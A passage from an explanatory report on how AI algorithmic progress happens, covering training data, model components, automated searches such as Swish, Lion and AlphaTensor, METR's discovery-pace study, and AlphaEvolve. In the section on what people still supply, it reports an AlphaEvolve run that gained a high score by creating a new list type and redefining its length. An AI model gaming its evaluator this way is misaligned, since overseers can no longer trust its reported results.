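and once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. The same economists offer another explanation for the historical pattern, which is that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. In that case, researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for different improvements and find them.

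### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with training data, which may have mattered more than most changes to the models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They tested the models mainly with easy multiple-choice questions. At their largest budget, $10^{19}$ calculations, the newer data had a multiplier of 12.0 and the newer designs 3.7. The Transformer could still have made a huge contribution, because even their 2019 design was a Transformer.

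Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it stopped large training runs from failing, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs. Clean data may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text.

Narrow automation had a bigger role in data than in model design. People collected the text and decided what counted as an improvement, but trained classifiers chose which pages to keep, at a scale no human team could match. Patel and Han also report the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find many such improvements by filtering data in different ways, training a model on each version and comparing the results.

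All these estimates are open to dispute. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's article, written by a co-author of that study, reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower. The article's best guess, which also covers training after the initial phase, is that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. With errors this large, exact shares deserve little weight. The evidence that the Transformer was unusually important is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its contribution.

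### The parts of a current model

Open models offer another way to trace credit, because their developers usually cite the source of each component. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a recent open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Much of the model's design comes from its predecessor, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers in more detail.

The model is a 40-layer Transformer. Its mixture of experts follows a scheme that DeepSeek's researchers published in 2024, and it spreads work evenly across the experts using another method that researchers published that year. In DeepSeek-V4, the component that records each fragment's position in the text came from Jianlin Su and colleagues. In 2019, Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich devised RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a manageable size.

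Attention, the operation that lets each fragment of text draw on earlier ones, has changed a great deal since 2017. The original version stores so much information about earlier text that long passages overwhelm a chip's memory. In 2019, Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, proposed a version that needed less memory but lowered quality somewhat. Later designs recovered most of that quality, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post. DeepSeek's newest version lets several layers share stored information and records it less precisely, which cuts the memory it takes up on the chip to about a quarter of what the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model needed. Another change, which builds on 2024 work by Sun and colleagues, lets most of a prompt skip much of the computation in the upper half of the network.

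Each layer also has a residual connection, a bypass that carries information past the layer unchanged. Researchers at Microsoft popularised these in 2015, and Zhu and colleagues later widened them into several parallel streams. DeepSeek's researchers found that the wider version often became unstable in deep networks. They fixed this by requiring the matrix that mixes the streams to have non-negative entries, with every row and column adding up to 1, so that the mixing can't amplify the signal.

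Most of the parameters learn through Muon, an optimiser that the researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced in 2024. An optimiser is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters. Muon treats each layer's parameters as a matrix and adjusts the proposed change so that it is about equally strong in every direction. If $X$ is the matrix of proposed changes and $S = XX^{T}$, each round of the calculation replaces $X$ with

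$$(aI + bS + cS^2)\,X,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged.

DeepSeek-V4 does this ten times. In the first eight, it sets $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. Jordan found these values by numerical optimisation, so a narrow search tuned three numbers in a method that people had invented.

DeepSeek's kernels also combine human work with automated tools. Engineers write them in a specialised programming language, whose compiler uses Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check facts about the arithmetic in the code. When Z3 proves that an optimisation is safe, the compiler can apply it. Z3 is a specialised system that improves the code used to build language models, although it works on small, exactly defined problems.

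General systems have started to do this kind of work too. The Chinese developer Moonshot reports that an early version of its Kimi K3 model handled most of the team's kernel optimisation late in development (Kimi, 2026). Moonshot does not say how much faster the kernels became or how much help the model had.

The citations don't establish who did the work behind each component. A paper with human authors may describe an idea or code that came from an AI system, and this possibility matters much more for the 2026 components than for the 2017 ones. The citations are better evidence of where ideas spread. DeepSeek uses Muon, which Moonshot had already used in a modified form for *Kimi K2* (2025). When Moonshot updated K3 in November 2026, it replaced 24 attention layers with a design from DeepSeek, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. This exchange of modest improvements between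 competitors is close to what Hanson predicted.

### Swish, a search result in everyday use

DeepSeek-V4 also contains SwiGLU, which derives partly from automated search. Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies a simple curve, called an activation function, to each number. Without these curves, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. For years the standard choice was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

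Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, all at Google, looked for something better in *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017). They built formulas from simple pieces, such as exponentials, sines, addition and multiplication. When the number of combinations was small, their program tried them all. For larger sets, a neural network proposed formulas, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat the kinds of proposal that had scored well. The evaluator trained a small image classifier with each formula and measured its accuracy. The best result was Swish,

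$$\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \sigma(\beta x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Replacing ReLU with Swish raised the accuracy of two larger image classifiers by 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points. However, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had already described the same function, with $\beta = 1$, in 2016, and Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had studied it independently in early 2017. The search rediscovered the function and produced much of the evidence that made it popular.

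Shazeer brought it into language models in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). He used a gate, an older human invention that computes two versions of a layer's output and multiplies them together, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. With Swish applied to one of the two versions, the result is SwiGLU:

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = \text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV.$$

$W$ and $V$ are matrices of learned parameters, and $\otimes$ multiplies matching entries. In Shazeer's experiments, most of the gain came from the gate rather than from Swish. Without a gate, ReLU reached a loss of 1.677 and Swish a slightly worse 1.683. With a gate, ReLU reached 1.645 and Swish 1.636. GELU, an activation function that Hendrycks and Gimpel had designed by hand, did marginally better than Swish with the same gate, at 1.633. Shazeer offered no explanation for these results.

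If nobody had run the search, developers would probably have used GELU in the gate and lost almost nothing. Gundlach and colleagues also found only a small gain from better activation functions. SwiGLU spread because it is a one-line change that works reliably. *DeepSeek-V4* now recommends replacing it with a function that needs less computation. Moonshot has replaced it in K3 with a variant that, according to *Kimi K3*, a summary of the model's technical report, stops very large values from growing out of control.

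### Searching for whole networks

Swish came out of a larger research effort called neural architecture search, in which a program designs neural networks. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started much of the modern work. One network, the controller, generated a description of another, including the size and number of filters in each layer and which layers to connect. The program trained the second network, measured its accuracy on images it had not seen, and used the result to adjust the controller. The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 chips. The best network had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, compared with 3.74% for a similar network designed by people.

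The search used a great deal of compute for a gain of 0.09 percentage points, so researchers looked for ways to use less. One was to search for a small block and stack copies of it into a large network. Another was weight sharing, in which every candidate uses parts of one big network, so the program doesn't have to train each one from scratch.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much search strategies contributed by keeping weight sharing but picking candidates at random. On a standard language task, their best network scored 55.5, where lower is better, against 55.7 for DARTS, a leading search method. On CIFAR-10, random search had an average error of 2.85%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS. Human researchers had filled the search space with components already known to work, so even a random choice usually produced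 a good network. Much of the credit for the earlier results therefore belongs to the people who designed the search space.

The restricted search space also limited what the programs could discover. A program that arranges known types of layer can't invent attention if nobody has included the necessary operations. In 2019, Google researchers started an evolutionary search from the Transformer itself. The result, the Evolved Transformer, did better on translation, but most developers kept the simpler original. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many proposed changes to the Transformer under the same conditions and found that most made no meaningful difference.

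In 2021, another Google search, Primer, started from basic operations and was more successful. One of its discoveries was that squaring the output of ReLU improves a language model, and Nvidia later used this in its Nemotron-4 models. As with Swish, a simple formula spread rather than the complete network.

Architecture search caught on in image recognition for phones. Google designed MobileNetV3 by combining automated search with manual changes, and used automated search to find the starting network for its widely used EfficientNet family. Search suited these tasks because the program could measure both accuracy and running time, and the models were small enough to test at close to full size, neither of which is true of a frontier language model.

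### Lion and VeLO

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google also tried to automate the invention of optimisers. They wrote AdamW, the standard optimiser, as a short program and let an evolutionary search add, delete and change its instructions. The search tested each version by training small models with it, and the researchers retested promising versions on larger tasks. They then removed unnecessary instructions, which left an optimiser called Lion.

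AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients (which give the direction in which a change would increase the error) and one of their squares. Lion keeps only the first, which saves memory. It mixes this average with the current gradient and uses only the sign of the result, so all parameters move by the same amount at each step, apart from a separate adjustment that shrinks large parameters. In the Google experiments, Lion reached the same accuracy on some image tasks with as little as a fifth of the compute. On language models, it performed similarly to AdamW or somewhat better.

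Google used Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search advertisements, and MosaicML used it to train a language model, MPT-7B. AdamW nevertheless remained the usual choice for language models until Muon began to replace it in some of them. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared carefully tuned optimisers on language models, and the fastest were hand-designed methods that, like Muon, treat parameters as matrices. The search that found Lion had started from AdamW, which handles every parameter separately, and never switched to matrices. Lenat had run into a similar obstacle with EURISKO. Muon's advantage may be modest, since Wen and colleagues found that the matrix methods were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

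VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022, goes further and replaces the formula with a neural network. The network takes in information such as gradients and the current loss, and outputs the change to each parameter. The researchers trained it on a wide variety of small learning tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute (a TPU is Google's AI chip). Users don't have to choose a learning rate or any other setting. On about half of the 83 test tasks, VeLO trained models at least four times as fast as Adam, AdamW's predecessor, did with a tuned learning rate.

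Metz and colleagues acknowledged that VeLO worked less well on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on very long runs, both of which are normal at the frontier. Fady Rezk and colleagues tested it independently in 2023 and concluded that it did need some tuning and was no faster than competing optimisers. Frontier developers did not adopt it. An optimiser made of learned parameters is also harder to repair than a short formula when an expensive training run goes wrong.

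### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

DeepMind's specialised systems improved more basic algorithms. AlphaTensor (Fawzi and colleagues, 2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computation in a neural network. The ordinary method uses 8 multiplications for a pair of 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use 7, and applying his method twice handles 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaTensor treated the search as a single-player game in which each move subtracts a simple piece from a three-dimensional grid of numbers that represents matrix multiplication. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, so the aim is to reduce the grid to all zeros in as few moves as possible.

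AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1, and neural networks need other numbers. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved on its record for 5×5 matrices by one multiplication. DeepMind also rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on particular chips and reported that the resulting methods multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than standard ones.

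The main libraries for AI chips still use the ordinary method of matrix multiplication. The chips have circuits designed for it, while methods with fewer multiplications need more additions and memory transfers and can increase rounding errors. The number of multiplications is easy to score, but it is a poor measure of how long the whole calculation takes.

AlphaDev (Mankowitz and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest case of adoption. It played a similar game in which each move adds one low-level instruction to a program that sorts a few numbers, and the score depends on correctness and speed. It shortened the program for three numbers from 18 instructions to 17 and the one for five from 46 to 42. The maintainers of a standard library for C++, a widely used programming language, accepted the new routines, which they could check completely and swap in without changing anything else. Programmers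 around the world now use them. The new routines were up to 70% faster for very short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. But sorting short lists accounts for very little of the work of training a language model, so the effect on AI progress was probably tiny.

### DiscoRL

Perhaps the best scientific result from a specialised improver is DiscoRL, described by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. People normally write the rule for that adjustment, including which quantities the agent should learn to predict. In DiscoRL, a separate neural network supplies the rule. It takes a stretch of play as input and sets targets for the agent's actions and predictions. Many agents learn from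 these targets in different games, and the program then changes the rule-setting network so that its targets lead to higher rewards.

The learning rule that Oh and colleagues found through automated search on 57 Atari games did better on those games than any existing rule. It also worked well on games that were not used in the search, which is a harder test of an algorithm. They calculated that the search used about as much experience as three ordinary experiments on all 57 games. A version trained in a wider range of environments did even better in new environments. This is good evidence that automated search can discover a learning rule that people had not found.

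Language model developers mostly use other rules. DeepSeek-V4, for example, learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers designed by hand. GRPO has a model write several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The search that found DiscoRL's rule ran on games, with much smaller networks, and nobody has publicly shown that the rule works better for language models. Developers might not gain much from a new rule anyway. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes the company's latest gains in this phase of training to more and better data and tasks, with "no algorithmic innovation".

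The comparison of discoveries favours people partly because many thousands of people worked on neural networks during these years, while only a few groups ran large automated searches. The historical record is good evidence that people supplied most of the important ideas, but weaker evidence about which approach produces more for a given amount of money or compute.

### Has the pace of public discovery changed?

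By 2026, language models were writing and testing algorithms themselves, both as agents and inside hybrid systems such as AlphaEvolve. If this were already making a large difference, records for efficient algorithms might be improving faster than before. To check for such a change, the evaluation group METR collected the histories of seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms and found no clear acceleration in any of them (*How much has discovery accelerated?*, August 2026).

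Two of the seven involve training neural networks quickly. In the nanoGPT speedrun, competitors race to train a small language model to a fixed loss on the same hardware. METR cites an estimate that training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019. Competitors credited AI in five contributions, a fairly small share of the total. Progress became steadier after September 2025, which might reflect AI use that competitors did not mention. The other contest is to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible on one chip. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, a good but not exceptional improvement by the contest's past standards.

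The other five histories contain almost no credited contributions from AI:

- Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength since 2013. One change credits a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.
- Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its releases from 2022 to 2025.
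- MIPLIB, a public library of similar problems, had its largest waves of improved solutions in 2019 and 2020.
- The Hutter Prize, for compressing a fixed piece of Wikipedia, has had no new record since October 2023.
- The best proven limit on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size has barely moved since 2010, and people proved every step.

Some of these are poor tests of recent AI. Gurobi usually releases one version a year, so its figures end before the most capable agents appeared, and the last two records change too rarely to show an acceleration. The lack of change in nanoGPT is more informative because, as METR notes, people have put a great deal of AI effort into it. Even there, AI might be making discoveries that people would otherwise have made a little later, which would leave the overall pace the same.

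The same method did detect a sharp change in computer security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 reported vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026, at least 18 of which were AI discoveries. METR also found some acceleration in mathematics, although its counts soon became outdated. It listed the Riemann hypothesis among the open Millennium Prize problems, and in November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof that Anthropic staff had found with the company's model, Claude. AI was therefore capable of original discoveries by 2026, which makes the flat record in optimisation harder to explain. METR's researchers call it "somewhat of a puzzle" and suggest that people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, or that some kinds of problem may be easier for AI than others.

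Secrecy is another possible explanation, and it limits what outsiders know about all frontier methods. AI companies have strong reasons to keep improvements in training efficiency to themselves, so their pace of discovery could have risen without showing in public contests. Some also limit what outsiders can do with their models. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Fable 5 model, quoted by METR, the company deliberately made the public version less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. The AI systems that compete for public records may therefore be weaker at this work than those the companies use themselves.

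## General models inside specialised search: AlphaEvolve and its relatives

Google DeepMind has been fairly open about AlphaEvolve, a hybrid system that it uses on its own data centres, chips and training code. Google's general language model, Gemini, rewrites programs inside an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, alters the better ones and tests the results. Google chose which successes to publish, but they include a measured effect on training a frontier model, which is rare for an automated search.

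### How the search works

AlphaEvolve's predecessor was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Language models often write things that are plausible but wrong, so FunSearch paired one with an evaluator that tested every program the model wrote. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the most points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. FunSearch worked on a single function of 10–20 lines, needed millions of samples from a small model, and did no better with a larger one.

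AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*. It also does better when the underlying model improves, so the general half of the hybrid matters more than it did in FunSearch. A run has five steps:

1. A person supplies a working program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores.
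2. The software picks a parent program and several other earlier programs from a database. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, along with any advice from the user.
3. A Gemini model proposes a change to the parent, usually by replacing particular blocks of code. The 2025 version used a fast model for quantity and a more capable one for occasional better ideas.
4. The software applies the change and runs the evaluator, starting with small or easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
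5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, and the process returns to step 2. Many copies of this loop run at once.

Only the third step needs a general model. Gemini uses its knowledge of programming and mathematics to alter programs, whereas earlier evolutionary systems relied on handwritten rules. The rest of the system is purpose-built. The database, for example, has to hold more than near-copies of the current best program, or the search will get stuck. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that evolutionary methods can maintain variety by letting several populations develop mostly separately, or by keeping good programs that differ in traits such as length and complexity.

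In mathematics, AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for the answer, rather than the answer itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) used this method for most of its 67 problems. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and was scored on the quality of what it found. One slow call to the general language model could therefore produce a narrow optimiser that searched millions of candidates with little compute, and these optimisers did most of the searching.

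AlphaEvolve's best-known result came from a similar arrangement. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard program that searches for ways to multiply matrices by gradually adjusting numbers. Over 15 successive changes, Gemini replaced the optimiser, added random noise to help the search explore, and added a penalty for numbers far from whole or half numbers. The resulting program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method, which AlphaTensor had beaten only in binary arithmetic. The hybrid thus did better than AlphaTensor, a specialised system, at the task AlphaTensor was built for. The researchers had helped, however, because their prompt asked for solutions close to whole numbers, which the penalty was a way of getting.

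### Results at Google

An early version of AlphaEvolve improved Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if its processors are idle. Let $c$ and $m$ be the fractions of a machine's free processing capacity and free memory that a new job would use. AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives each suitable machine the score

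$$-\left(c + m + \frac{c}{m} + \frac{m}{c}\right),$$

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms have their smallest sum when $c = m$, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. Google tested the rule in a simulator and then introduced it everywhere, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Engineers chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and they could read and debug it.

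AlphaEvolve also improved a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. To multiply two large matrices, a chip cuts them into tiles and works through them in turn. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on many details of the chip. Engineers can run a separate search for every new shape, which interrupts their work, or write a general rule by hand, which takes a long time. AlphaEvolve wrote such a rule, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule written by experts, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Novikov and colleagues report that this took days instead of several months of engineering, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the engineering previously took weeks.

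The announcement also reports a speedup of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention operation. AlphaEvolve edited low-level code that a compiler had already optimised and that people seldom touch. The gain applied to one configuration of a model that Google runs for users, so it sped up inference rather than training. In chip design, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, but Google's other design software independently found the same improvement later in the process, so it would have happened without AlphaEvolve.

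A year later, Google was using the system more widely. Google DeepMind's May impact report, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes it as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It cut unnecessary writes to storage in Spanner, Google's database system, by 20%, and led to compiler improvements that shrank software by nearly 9%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models.

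These are selected successes, and the report doesn't say how many attempts failed. Klarna's result may be so much larger than Google's because its code had more room for improvement than the Gemini kernel, which Google's experts had already worked hard on. The 2026 report gives no further reduction in Gemini's training time, so the 1% from 2025 is still the best public figure for AlphaEvolve's effect on frontier training.

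### Why a 23% gain became 1%

Code that runs 1.23 times as fast takes $1/1.23$, or about 81%, of its previous time, which is a saving of about 19%. If the kernel originally took a fraction $f$ of Gemini's training time, then

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad f \approx 0.053.$$

The kernel therefore took about 5% of training time. Google rounded the 1%, so the true share could be from about 3% to 8%. Amdahl's law again limits the gain, because even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel infinitely fast, training time would have fallen by only about 5%.

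A faster kernel does the same calculations in less time, so a company can train more with the same chips. This is similar to the effect of a compute multiplier, though a faster kernel isn't strictly one. Saving 1% of the time is like having about 1% more chips. Doubling the amount of training the chips could do would take about 69 such savings, and matching the tenfold yearly gain that Epoch AI estimates for better methods would take about 229 a year.

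The chip's speed also limits how much a kernel can improve. An invention like the Transformer has no such limit, but it is much harder to score. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each candidate. That is enough to time a kernel or train a small model, but a frontier training run takes millions of chip-hours. AlphaEvolve can therefore test training methods only on small models, so, like the earlier searches, it can miss inventions that help mainly at large scale.

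The 1% reduction would save $1 million on a training run that costs $100 million, and Google can use the same rule in later runs. The time saved for engineers may matter more to the pace of research, since they can work on something else instead of spending months tuning a kernel. Google has not published an estimate of that effect.

Gemini had helped to speed up its own training, which resembles recursive self-improvement, but a faster run produces the same model, no better at finding the next improvement. For the improvements to compound, Google would have to use the saved compute to train a more capable Gemini. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as "moderate" and say that each round takes months. They also suggest training later models on what AlphaEvolve finds, which could pass on some of its ability directly. In Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, the published savings alone suggest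 a $k$ far below 1.

### Testing the parts

Novikov and colleagues removed AlphaEvolve's components one at a time and tested it on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping). On both tasks, performance dropped when they removed the background information from the prompt, and when they removed evolution by repeatedly giving the model the original program instead of the improved ones. On matrix multiplication, it also dropped when they used only a small model or let the system change only one part of the program.

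On this evidence, both the model and the search contribute. But the experiment covered only two tasks, with three runs of each version of the system on each target. It also compared AlphaEvolve with versions of itself with a part removed, and a simpler system designed to work without that part might do better than any of them.

How much the choice of model matters seems to depend on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per unit of text it read and 30 times less per unit it wrote. On a fairly easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the best published result for much less money, a few dollars in all. On a harder problem, it couldn't find the most elaborate solutions. A mixture of the two models sometimes did better than an expensive model alone, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions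 added variety.

### Two simple alternatives

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked whether the evolutionary machinery is necessary and built two much simpler systems. Independent sampling generates many programs with a language model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, adds a random selection of those that ran to the prompt for the next batch, and repeats this a few times. Neither system uses the central idea of evolution, which is to favour high-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model.

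AlphaEvolve was not available for the comparison, so the researchers used similar systems, mainly the open-source ShinkaEvolve. They ran the comparison on four kinds of task, each with a different limit on resources.

| Task | Limit | Purpose-built system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper | $20 of model use per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Sequential sampling matched or beat it on 6, independent sampling on 4 |
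| Scaffolds that help a small model answer competition mathematics questions | Number of scaffolds tested | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | Independent sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve |
| Ten machine learning competitions | 24 hours on one chip | AIDE | Sequential sampling beat it on 6, independent sampling matched or beat it on 2 |
| Ten difficult optimisation problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Each simple system beat it on 8 |

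In the scaffold test, an even simpler method at first did better than all the searches: asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had tested each scaffold on too few questions, so they tended to pick scaffolds that had scored well by luck. When the researchers retested the most promising candidates more carefully, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a vote among ten answers. The improvement came from the evaluation, since the researchers hadn't changed how candidates were generated.

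The mathematical problems provide the clearest evidence about the search space, the set of candidates a search can reach. One problem is to find the smallest possible upper limit on a quantity from Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple systems all lowered the best published value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a wider range of functions. With the same budget of $20, ShinkaEvolve and both simple systems reached 0.3482. Rewriting the problem produced more than ten times the improvement that came from changing the search method. Li and Talwalkar's random architecture search had also shown how much results depend on the search space.

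Hints in the prompt also made a difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square suggests good arrangements and suitable software. The system reached its best published result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plainer prompt. A comparison that gives one system better hints can therefore make that system's search look better than it is.

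The study's main weaknesses are its small budget and its use of only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the simple systems reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge, so this doesn't prove that its search method was better. But the kissing number problem was one of the two on which Novikov and colleagues found that evolution helped. Evolution may matter more when a good solution needs a long series of improvements. ShinkaEvolve's low score suggests that selecting high-scoring programs isn't enough by itself.

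Both simple systems still need an evaluator, and generating many programs and keeping the best is itself a search, so these results don't show that a language model can do the job alone. The systems also need a model that can write useful programs. In this study they used Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout, while ShinkaEvolve sometimes used cheaper models. The study is evidence that a capable model with a good evaluator can often manage without elaborate rules for selecting programs. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, also gives some reason to doubt that AlphaEvolve's particular search is essential, because its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

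### New ideas and better numbers

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined what the model contributes during a run, which final scores don't show. It recorded 121 runs of four systems like AlphaEvolve, with five language models, and classified more than 10,000 changes to the programs. The most common change was adjusting numbers, but structural changes and the use of outside software libraries were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same program's ancestry.

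The researchers then took unfinished programs from the middle of mathematical runs, kept their structure unchanged, and tuned only the numbers. They used Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes TPE, with 24 tests per program. The tuned program matched or beat the best score from the whole evolutionary run in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. In one case, 100 rounds of evolution had reached a score of 0.521, and tuning an earlier program reached 0.886.

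This suggests that it is efficient to have the language model devise the structure of a program and a classical optimiser set the numbers. In this experiment, the model also helped with the second stage by choosing which numbers to tune and the range for each. People had partly done this for TPE in the comparison on Karpathy's script. The evidence covers only mathematical problems, many of which have several numbers that are easy to isolate and quick to test.

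### What people still supply

Google's engineers chose the kernel, collected the matrix shapes and built the data centre simulator before AlphaEvolve could start. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a mathematical problem, but AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert on the problem.

Even a small hint could improve AlphaEvolve's results. In one experiment, researchers wanted the smallest possible set of points with a certain geometric property, chosen from a grid of $q^2$ points. At first, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about $q \log q$ of them. The researchers then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, a much larger number when $q$ is large, but didn't say how. AlphaEvolve immediately found much better sets, and eventually reached that figure. The researchers could give this hint because mathematicians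 already knew the answer, but on an open research question there may be nobody who can supply one.

People also have to keep correcting the evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One run got a high score by creating a new type of list and redefining its length. In another case, a participant wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The number of planes alone didn't show whether the search was getting closer, so the participant and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges. Users often ran a short experiment, found a problem with the score, and started again with a better one.

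General models have begun to take over some of this work too. In the version the mathematicians used, one AI assistant turned a plain-language description into a starting program and an evaluator, and another looked for known loopholes. Neither was fully reliable, but they made AlphaEvolve usable for people who rarely write code. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a result is correct, can close some of the remaining loopholes. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) combined it with teams of AI agents to improve algorithms for simulating chemistry and fusion. This works when people can define a correct answer exactly, as they can for a quantum algorithm or a kernel but not for most questions about how to train a better model.

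## Experiments that set general agents against specialised methods

AlphaEvolve combines a general model with a purpose-built search, so its results are weak evidence about how one would do against the other. Ferreira and colleagues' study of Karpathy's *autoresearch* script is more direct evidence, because it compares language models with classical optimisers on the same code and with the same training time. Several groups have also trained models specifically to write kernels and tested them against general models.

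### Nine methods on one script

Ferreira and colleagues ran each method three times, with a different random seed each time. Each run had 24 hours of training, enough for 288 full five-minute trials. Most runs included more trials because configurations that needed too much memory usually crashed within 30 seconds. A crash counted as a score of 100, far worse than the score of any working configuration.

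Four of the methods were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts scores with a collection of decision trees. Two were versions of LLAMBO, in which a language model predicts scores. One agent proposed values for the 14 settings directly, and another rewrote the training code. The ninth method was the hybrid, Centaur. In the main comparison, the language model was always Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers then tried other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, for code editing and for Centaur.

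The code-editing agent was simpler than the agents programmers use. For each trial, it received the best script so far and the results of earlier trials, and had to return a complete new script. It had no tools, so it couldn't look up a paper or test a change before submitting it.

### How TPE and CMA-ES choose a trial

TPE's two statistical models are probability distributions over the settings $x$: $\ell(x)$ for the best few trials so far and $g(x)$ for the rest. TPE draws some candidates from $\ell$ and runs the one with the highest ratio

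$$\frac{\ell(x)}{g(x)}.$$

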